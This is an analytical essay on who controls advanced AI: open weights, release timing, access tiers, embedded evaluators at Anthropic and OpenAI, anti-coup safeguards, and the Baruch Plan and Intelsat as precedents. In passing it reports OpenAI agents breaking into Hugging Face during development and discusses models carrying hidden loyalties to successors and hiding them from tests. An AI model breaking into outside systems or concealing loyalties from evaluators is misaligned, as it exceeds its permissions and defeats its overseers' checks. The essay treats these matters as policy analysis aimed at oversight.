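A copy of the weights is useful only to someone with the computers to run it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Oracle signed the letter. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that open weights do not reduce this concentration, and that they give the public a company's product but no say in how the company behaves.

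Suppose a company and a university have the same model, but the company can run a million copies and the university can run a hundred. The university can check what the model does and build its own tools with it, but it can't match a million AI researchers, lawyers and lobbyists working at once. The hardware needed to run the largest open models also limits misuse, and Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. But a cost high enough to exclude most criminals would also exclude most of the small organisations that were supposed to gain power.

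The owners of computers don't use all of them for their own AI, though. Epoch AI also found that the leading AI companies were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing power, so others could rent some of the rest. That may not last, because the leading companies' share could grow quickly within a few years. Smaller models need much less hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how organisations in poorer countries can run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs, but adds that the same freedom allows people to remove the safeguards.

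The figures on who uses open models seem to conflict. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open ones cost a sixth as much to deploy. Yet by April 2026 Chinese developers' models, which are mostly open-weight, handled more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they are probably not typical. Open weights seem to give more choice to people with technical skills than to everyone else.

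The most serious limit is that companies don't publish their strongest models. As the simple model of the lead showed, a follower can be only a few months behind and still face a leader many times as capable. Five executives with a withheld model would keep most of their advantage over people with last year's open one. Published weights therefore protect people better against a supplier that raises its prices or cuts them off than against a small group planning to seize power. They still help against such a group, because it can't switch off the copies its opponents already have.

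Publishing the withheld models themselves would remove the gap, but it would also give everybody the capabilities that companies withheld because they seemed dangerous.

### Releasing models sooner

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, argues that companies should not delay a model's public release unless they also slow down development and their own use of the model. The argument applies whether or not they publish the weights.

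The reasoning starts with a company that uses a new model internally to build a stronger successor. If the first model secretly serves its own goals, or those of one executive, it can pass them on to the successor. Safety tests before the successor's public release may then come too late, because the successor might hide its loyalties or help its makers win the political argument over releasing it. While the tests delay the release, everyone else has only older models.

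Delay also makes it harder for the public to understand AI progress, because people learn what AI can do largely by using it. If the best public model is months behind, journalists and legislators will judge the technology by an outdated version. The post draws on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress speed up, which helps explain why nobody else acts in time. Sharing a model only with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefit to public understanding. Wider release would also help outside researchers study AI safety and give more people the tools that insiders have.

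According to the post, the effect of delaying release on misuse depends on the time horizon. Delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk for weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because a series of smaller releases teaches people what the risks are and lets more defenders prepare. Over longer periods, delay is probably harmful, because the greatest dangers may come from technologies invented by much stronger AI, and a society that has adjusted step by step should handle them better. Early release would also help rivals with their own AI research, which the post describes as plausibly the biggest drawback.

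Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have it four months later. Under the post's proposal, Anthropic would have released it soon after training, on the grounds that such a model poses a low risk of global catastrophe. That may be right, but an attack can do a lot of damage without being a global catastrophe. An immediate public release would have let criminals use the model to look for the same flaws that Glasswing's partners were looking for, before anyone had repaired them.

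The argument is stronger for the withheld models of November 2026, because the public can't judge them at all. But if they are as hard to control as employees reportedly fear, early release might be reckless. The post's alternative of also slowing development and internal use fits that case better.

### Institutions between secrecy and release

Several writers reject the choice between trusting a few companies and publishing everything. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez argued that weak open models would be safe but would not change who holds power, and that governments would probably not allow open models as strong as the best closed ones. They proposed well-funded non-profit institutions that do their own advanced research, train experts and advise governments.

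Trusted researchers there could examine a company's model from the inside without the company publishing its weights. Asawa and Gonzalez noted that companies currently decide who gets such access, what the researchers may study and when the access ends. They compared their idea to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether it is good enough to sell. Konwinski wants a similar "research commons" with its own computers and models, but concedes that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest AI companies.

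These institutions would let more people notice and report that a company was misusing its model, but they would not give a hospital or small business access to the model. They would also need income that neither the companies nor the government could easily cut. Asawa and Gonzalez suggest permanent backing from government, industry and philanthropists. They note that the leading AI companies began with similar public-spirited aims, but needed so much money that they added profit-making arms, which created conflicts of interest.

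The Manhattan Institute instead proposes a trade. AI companies want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that this range may be narrow. Özcan and colleagues would base how openly a model is released on the evidence that it is safe. Approved researchers could download some riskier models, and others could use them in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

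### A head start for defenders

A holder can also release a model in two stages, first to people who maintain important software, so that they can use it to find and repair flaws in that software, and later to everyone else. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues left room for something like this in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which argued that developers should not publish the weights of some very capable models, "at least not initially".

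The head start is useful only until a rival releases something similar. Suppose a new model can find 1,200 flaws in widely used software and defenders can repair 100 a month, so repairing them all takes a year. If someone publishes the weights of an equally good model after six months, 600 flaws will still be open. Even a repaired flaw stays dangerous on computers whose owners haven't installed the update. Giving defenders more help with repairs may therefore be more useful than a longer delay.

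A head start is also a period of exclusive access, and it carries the same political risks while it lasts. The holder could reduce these risks by announcing an end date and choosing a broad group of defenders. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a more extreme version, in which the public's models always stay well behind the defenders'. This gap would be expensive and hard to maintain, and if a much stronger model then became public, people would be badly prepared for it.

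Repairing software first does not protect against biological threats, where defence may require developing and distributing a vaccine. But a hosted model can refuse dangerous requests in biology with less harm to defenders than in cybersecurity. Offering a filtered service to everyone may therefore keep most of the benefits of wide access, but publishing the weights would let users remove the filter.

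### What would settle the argument

Giving everyone better models could make computers safer or less safe. Suppose an attacker and a defender use equally good models to search a program with ten flaws, and whether one finds a given flaw doesn't depend on whether the other does. The table shows the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has not repaired.

| Chance that each model finds a given flaw | Defender repairs every flaw it finds | Defender repairs half of them |
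|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

Better models for both sides help the defender if it repairs everything in time, but not at all if it repairs only half. Two copies of the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, which makes it even more important who acts first.

Supporters of open weights would therefore have to show that defenders, including hospitals and small firms that still run old software, can repair their systems quickly enough. They would have to show separately that defenders can respond quickly enough in biology, where the letter's comparison with open-source software is little help. If they accept some extra attacks in order to disperse power, they need evidence that open weights do disperse it, even though chips are concentrated in few hands and open models lag behind withheld ones.

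Opponents would have to show that publishing a particular model adds to what attackers can already do with older open models, stolen accounts and search engines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that found little evidence of added risk for the most commonly cited kinds of misuse. But that analysis predates models that can carry out a long attack on a simulated network by themselves, as Kimi K3 sometimes did, so it can't establish whether publishing current models adds risk.

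For cyberattacks, researchers could compare the number of break-ins that involve a newly published model with the number of flaws defenders use it to repair. But they would get the result after the release, when nobody could take the weights back. For biology, the result could come after a pandemic had started, so the evidence has to come from tests before release.

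## Rules and outside checks for companies that restrict access

Tests before release don't cover models that a developer never plans to release, and they can't show whether a company chose its customers fairly. Some people who want to keep dangerous models restricted have therefore proposed rules for the companies that hold them, so that everyone else doesn't have to rely on those companies' goodwill.

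Such rules could apply at several points to the hypothetical company with three versions of its model. A public body might choose who gets the version without the cyber filter, inspectors might examine the staff version, and a lock might stop the chief executive from using the staff version unobserved. Each measure depends on what its enforcers can see and what they can compel the company to do. The company can ignore an inspector who can't give orders, however much she sees, and it can steer the decisions of an official who can give orders but sees only what the company shows her.

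### Who chooses the recipients

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a 2026 essay by the political scientist Andy Hall, proposes turning the project into an industry-wide body with its own board and funding. The body would test new models using standard methods that developers know in advance, so that reviews would be quick and predictable. Hall helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about what users may post.

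Hall took his conditions for success from industries that police themselves. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against all of them. Makers of electrical goods seek certificates from Underwriters Laboratories because building codes, insurers and shops rely on those certificates. Hall thinks such schemes are more credible when the assessors are independent experts, nearly everyone takes part, staying out puts a company at a serious disadvantage, and regulators, insurers or courts back the results.

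Cloud companies could press developers to join by accepting only certified models. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft did this, an uncertified developer would lose its main sales channels. Hall suggests using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans deceptive business practices, as legal backing. A company that publicly joined the body and then ignored its findings could be liable for misleading people. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which sets privacy rules for online advertisers, already works this way and has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

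But the cloud companies have conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google sells a competing model. A developer could also avoid Section 5 by never joining, or by promising very little. And a certificate matters only for models on sale, so the version the hypothetical company keeps for its staff would never need one.

An industry body would also be private, yet its choice of who may defend themselves first would partly be foreign policy. Suppose two rival governments claim to rule the same country and both ask for a model to protect their ministries. Whether the company says yes to one, both or neither, its answer affects who wins. If an allied government starts jailing the opposition, someone has to decide whether its cybersecurity agency keeps access. Even a neutral-sounding rule like "credible defenders first" depends on who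 applies it. An American company may think first of the firms that protect American consumers, while people in a smaller country may trust their own government's agency more.

No company has a mandate to settle such questions. This objection is weaker when access goes to people who maintain widely used software, because almost everyone benefits when they repair it. Government selection does not solve the problem by itself either. The American officials who approved GPT-5.6 Sol's first partners in June 2026 worked for an elected president but had no published criteria.

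*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies write the criteria for access. It sorts AI systems into three tiers. In the first, anyone could use or download a system for learning, even anonymously. In the second, researchers and businesses would have to register for more capable systems and, as the risk rises, identify themselves. In the third, only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, which would stay on the developer's servers with full logging.

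A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field is, and its intended use together with its safety record. The system gets the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates. A homework tutor that could run for days with authority over outside accounts would therefore probably be in the top tier, even though its maker intended it for schools.

Toh and Jain considered three ways to assign the tiers. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Legal thresholds have authority, but they are coarse and slow to change. The paper recommends the third option, independent evaluators such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical rules of the internet. Like the proposed body, the IETF can't compel anyone, but companies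 follow its standards because their products otherwise fail to connect with everyone else's. The comparison is weakened by the lack of a similar penalty for a developer that ignored an access tier, and governments would have to impose one.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, wants to limit a developer's power over customers it has already accepted. Wang agrees that developers should have a strong say over which dangerous capabilities they release, but argues that a hospital or bank using an AI system should decide whether a particular action goes ahead, because it knows the circumstances and has to answer for the result. Wang calls letting the developer decide "authority without consequence". This limit would protect customers from interference by the developer, but it would not help people the developer turns away.

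### A duty to serve everyone on equal terms

Competition law can require a powerful supplier to serve those it has turned away. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered the railways that jointly controlled the terminals and river crossings at St Louis to admit competitors on equal terms. Later courts developed this ruling into the *essential facilities* doctrine, which can apply when a monopolist could feasibly share something that competitors need and can't reasonably build themselves, but refuses to do so.

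Such a duty would require an AI company to publish its conditions and sell to everyone who met them, so it could no longer favour friends or cut off a bank for criticising it. It could still vet customers, much as a railway can refuse to carry explosives for anyone without a permit.

The existing doctrine probably doesn't go that far. It applies only to monopolists, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell similar models. American courts have also become wary of it. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said it had never recognised the doctrine and stressed that Verizon did not otherwise sell the service in question to the public. By that reasoning, the doctrine would be especially hard to apply to a withheld model.

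A legislature could create the duty directly, as many have for telephone and electricity companies. It would then have to decide whether the holder must also serve competitors, who might train on its model's answers. Including competitors would increase leakage, while exempting them would let the holder decide who counts as a competitor. In either case, the holder could keep its best model to itself, because a duty to treat customers equally wouldn't require it to sell every model.

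### Telling the public about withheld models

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies should at least not hide such models. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced an advanced capability three to nine months after it first appeared. He expected a company with AGI to stay silent longer, for fear of a backlash and faster rivals, and to use the time to build something stronger.

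During those months, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

Telling the president might not improve matters. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one whom the company had told early, with warnings about Chinese spies, might see the whistleblower as a traitor. Even an executive with bad intentions would then have reason to tell the White House. Kokotajlo also doubted that secrecy would keep out the right people, since the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress while Stalin's spies reported on it.

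He once opposed openness because he thought it would make companies race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they were racing about as hard as they could anyway. His compromise keeps the weights secret but makes much else public. A company whose models reached certain scores would publish its best internal results on every important capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all the models it used internally. It would also publish a *safety case*, a reasoned explanation of why it was not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise it openly.

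These measures differ greatly in how much they help competitors. A competitor can learn what is possible from published scores, but it gets no answers to train on. Giving 10,000 users access to a withheld model would remove much of its protection against distillation, because a few of them might sell their transcripts. Since the company produces the published scores itself, outsiders would need to repeat some of the tests.

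Kokotajlo conceded that the same few people would still make the decisions, but he hoped that more critics would improve those decisions and make it harder for a small group to seize power unnoticed. One commenter replied that if a company made its project public, the president would probably take control of it, and that no existing process would let humanity as a whole decide what to do with it. The worry about the president is reasonable, but secrecy doesn't prevent a takeover if the company has already told him.

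Companies have not adopted anything like the full proposal. In November 2026, anonymous employees who spoke to Axios were the public's main source of information about how strong Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were thought to be.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could confirm such reports without giving thousands of people access to a dangerous model. They used to test mainly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for safety risks, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before release and the risk depends heavily on how the company monitors it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, so no test of a final version could have caught them.

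The investigation of that break-in also showed how little a short visit can achieve. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong or left out important details.

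In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic opened its systems to METR in October, and OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of any of the OpenAI arrangements.

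| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
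| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | Two reports, but OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence |

Anthropic's terms are more generous. The METR team has company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove details such as customer data and parts of a model's design from METR's reports. But METR can say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

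OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that information is missing but not necessarily what it is.

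The other three assessors at OpenAI have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a smaller job than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

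Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they need these conversations to be candid because a company's documents may not mention the problems that worry its staff.

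A dispute in October may have made employees less candid with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the two men will hesitate to talk to an assessor.

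Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. Evaluators at its lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, although a group of evaluators had called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need.

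Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that even METR was not a meaningful check, a month before the company published its terms. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also considered it too small. In August, Anthropic's most-used internal platform was running about 30,000 AI agents at a time, or 5,000 for each member of METR's team.

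Gyges' most important objection is that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which government inspectors work permanently inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its inspectors, and its supervisors can order it to change. METR can only publish what it finds. That still gives it some power, because Anthropic would attract attention if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. That power is weaker if a finding has to stay confidential or the public doesn't care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, which makes more sense for a security flaw than for misconduct.

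The announced assessments at OpenAI also concentrate on misbehaving models. As described, none covers who may use the strongest model or for what. Apollo will check whether models work against their developer's intentions, but a model that obediently helped a chief executive plan a seizure of power would pass that test. METR's scope at Anthropic is broader, because Amodei's pledge included checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. METR could catch misuse by executives this way only if Anthropic had a commitment that covers it.

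### Rules that bind the leaders

Forethought's 2025 report on coups recommends training AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including executives, get round a company's security or give a model a hidden loyalty. The company would log internal use and review it for suspicious patterns, since a single request to find a security flaw or write a lobbying plan can look innocent. Ideally, the company would train no version of a model without safeguards. If it had such a version, people could use it only through a monitored service or with the approval of several others.

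At the hypothetical company, the chief executive might need the security chief and an independent board member to approve each use of the unfiltered model. The board would receive the log. The chief executive could replace the security chief with someone more compliant, but replacing the board member would be harder and more noticeable.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still thinks they would help, because a leader may never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity, and because no one person can cancel terms in a government contract. Some of those terms would also have to restrict the government. That has seemed less likely since 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company objected to some military uses of AI. Other suppliers may conclude that setting conditions for the government would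 hurt their business.

Auditors would need to do far more than question a finished model to find hidden loyalties. Forethought proposes giving them the training data, the training code and the full history of changes to that code. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that nobody could insert a loyalty alone. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and store copies of it in several places. The fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty inserted earlier.

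The report would also share capabilities with people who can check on each other, but not all capabilities with the same people:

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Political and military strategy | Usually the public; otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Cyber offence and defence | First the people who secure critical systems, under supervision |
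| Weapons development | Few users, with several government bodies supervising |

An opposition party with access to the same strategic adviser as the president could ask it what the president might be planning. But each added user is another possible source of leaks. Forethought accepts that risk because it considers access by a single actor the most dangerous arrangement.

Forethought's advice on government purchasing involves a similar trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier of military AI has a 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one has done so rises to 27%, while the chance that all three have falls to 0.1%. Buying from several suppliers therefore makes a disloyal unit more likely but a wholly disloyal army much less likely. This helps only if the loyal units can stop the disloyal ones and the suppliers are independent.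 If all three used the same company's AI to write their code, one hidden loyalty could spread to all of them, so Forethought also wants suppliers to develop military systems with AI from several companies.

### What current law covers

No law requires this whole package, but some require parts of it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the clearest about models that a company uses only internally. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

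| | Status in late November 2026 | Models used only internally | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Uncertain | Demand information, test models and impose fines |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably covered, since the amended text closely follows California's | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
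| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Depends on what companies choose to show their auditors | Nothing, because it is voluntary |

The summaries that companies send to California are confidential, so they inform a few officials, but not the public, about what a withheld model can do. The law also defines catastrophic risk mainly as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control, so the definition probably wouldn't cover an executive who quietly used a model to gain political influence. The law's protection for whistleblowers may be more useful here, because employees are most likely to notice such misuse.

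The EU AI Act gives officials stronger powers, but its duties mainly concern models that developers offer on the European market. It excludes models used only for research and development before they are offered there. However, its preamble says that models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant duties. As Toh and Jain note, the act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A company that sold its older models in Europe and kept its newest one in California could argue that the act didn't cover the newest. None of these laws specifies which applicants a company should accept for a restricted model.

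The White House accord of 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary but has had some effect, since OpenAI wrote that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. If Hall is right about Section 5, the FTC could perhaps pursue a signatory that ignored its public promises. But nobody has tested this on the accord, and President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

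Officials have been more willing to act after something goes wrong. The FTC opened an industry-wide investigation, and in November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an invited evaluator, but it can't undo a successful seizure of power.

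### Whether oversight protects the leading companies

Rules can also help the companies they are supposed to restrain. Hall warns that a badly designed Glasswing body could become a cartel, with competitors begging for licences that Anthropic and other established companies would prefer to refuse. Compliance costs also favour large companies. A $10 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion, but 20% at one earning $50 million. Evaluators are also scarce, and the largest companies already work with METR and Apollo, so a newcomer might have to wait.

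Legislators can answer part of this objection by exempting smaller companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. This exemption carries a risk, because a small company could acquire dangerous capabilities cheaply by distilling a larger company's model. But a small company is less likely to have the computers, customers and political connections needed to turn those capabilities into lasting power.

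The content of the rules matters more than the number of companies they cover. Requiring newcomers to get permission to build or sell a model helps the established companies, while requiring the established companies to disclose withheld models, admit inspectors and serve customers on equal terms takes away some of their advantage. The body Hall proposes would do some of both, since it would certify newcomers and supervise the leaders. Its independence would therefore matter most when it decided whether to certify a competitor of the leaders.

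Without rules, the leading companies would still decide who gets their models, as Anthropic did in April 2026. So the risk that rules would entrench these companies is a good reason to keep them out of decisions about their competitors, but a weak reason to leave them unsupervised.

Governments are harder to guard against. An agency strong enough to inspect and command every AI company could also serve a president who wanted the technology for himself. Forethought proposes giving information to legislators from all the major parties as well as to the executive, so that neither branch could easily misuse it alone. That might protect Americans from their own government, but people in other countries also depend on these models and can't vote for the president or Congress.

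## Joint ownership and benefit sharing between countries

People who depend on another country's AI models might gain a say over them if their own governments owned part of the technology. The United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with an atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The Authority would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and, to some extent, produce power under licence.

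The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones, and tell the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy, but only after the control system was working and the countries had agreed on punishments for violators. However, one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could abandon the process partway through while losing little. The table simplifies the stages, and the treaty would have had to settle their details.

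| If the plan collapsed after... | The Soviet Union | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| The survey of raw materials | Has revealed its uranium deposits | Keeps its bombs, plants and know-how |
| The Authority takes over dangerous plants | Has given up its own route to a bomb | Keeps the bombs it has already made |
| American disarmament | Has no bombs | Has no bombs, but has scientists who have built them |

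Suppose each of these three stages had a 10% chance of failing. The chance of completing all three would be only about 73%, but the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium at the start. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made a similar criticism at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

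Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked such punishment. The Soviet government thought the United States and its allies dominated the UN, so it saw the veto as its protection against an Authority that would be American in practice. Critics in Washington considered the quarrel almost pointless and argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war, however the Security Council voted.

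Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Like Baruch's plan, Gromyko's put the main risk on the other country, since the United States would have had to disarm before it could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb.

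OSTI's *international control*, part of an American government history, says neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin made one adjustment in November, approving a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification at all. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

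A fairer order of stages would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it failed for several independent reasons, including Stalin's bomb programme, growing mistrust, and the belief of many American officials that they needed the bomb to defend Europe. They add that even if relations had been better, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because several American generals favoured a preventive war and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

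American officials also overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. A holder that expects to stay ahead for decades has little reason to share control early, when others would value its offer most.

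Still, the United States seriously considered giving up its atomic monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the recent war and to the destruction of two cities, which showed everyone what the bomb could do. Governments may have to decide about advanced AI without such a clear warning. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that more atomic bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while there is no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being strategically valuable. A country that is behind in AI may therefore find it harder to feel safe.

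### Intelsat

The United States later shared ownership of communications satellites with its allies, even though it could have built a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the Kennedy administration wanted to impress developing countries and win a quick victory in the space race. The administration also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries, and it needed other governments to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

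Congress created a private company, COMSAT, for this purpose in 1962. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. Members invested money and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data.

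Intelsat based each country's votes on its expected use of the system, which Intelsat estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but needed another 12.5% of the votes to approve the most important ones.

Suppose the Europeans opposed a contract to launch a satellite. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% of the votes between them, so the United States would still be four percentage points short even with the support of all three. After 60 days without agreement, however, the additional votes required for contracts, budgets and launches fell to 8.5%. The United States could then go ahead without Europe if all three countries supported it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

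The United States got this much control by promising to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40% however much it used the system. They also ended COMSAT's role as manager and made it easier for members to set up separate regional systems. American officials had expected to lose influence and cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. Intelsat had already reached every inhabited continent by 1969. It had almost no competition in international satellite communications for over a decade, and its members privatised it in 2001.

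Forethought suggests that countries could model a joint project for advanced AI on Intelsat. A few allies would quickly sign an interim agreement. The United States would have the most votes, but important decisions would also need support from other countries. Forethought considers Intelsat a promising model if governments want such a project, but does not claim that the project would be desirable.

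Intelsat is weaker evidence for sharing dangerous technology than it first appears. The American government kept its monopoly on Western launch rockets, which could also have carried nuclear warheads, and armed forces had their own classified satellites. The allies thus got a share of the commercial system without getting the most dangerous technology, much as they could buy American reactor fuel without getting the enrichment plants. AI would be harder to divide this way, because a model that can write software for a bank may also be able to hack into a bank's systems.

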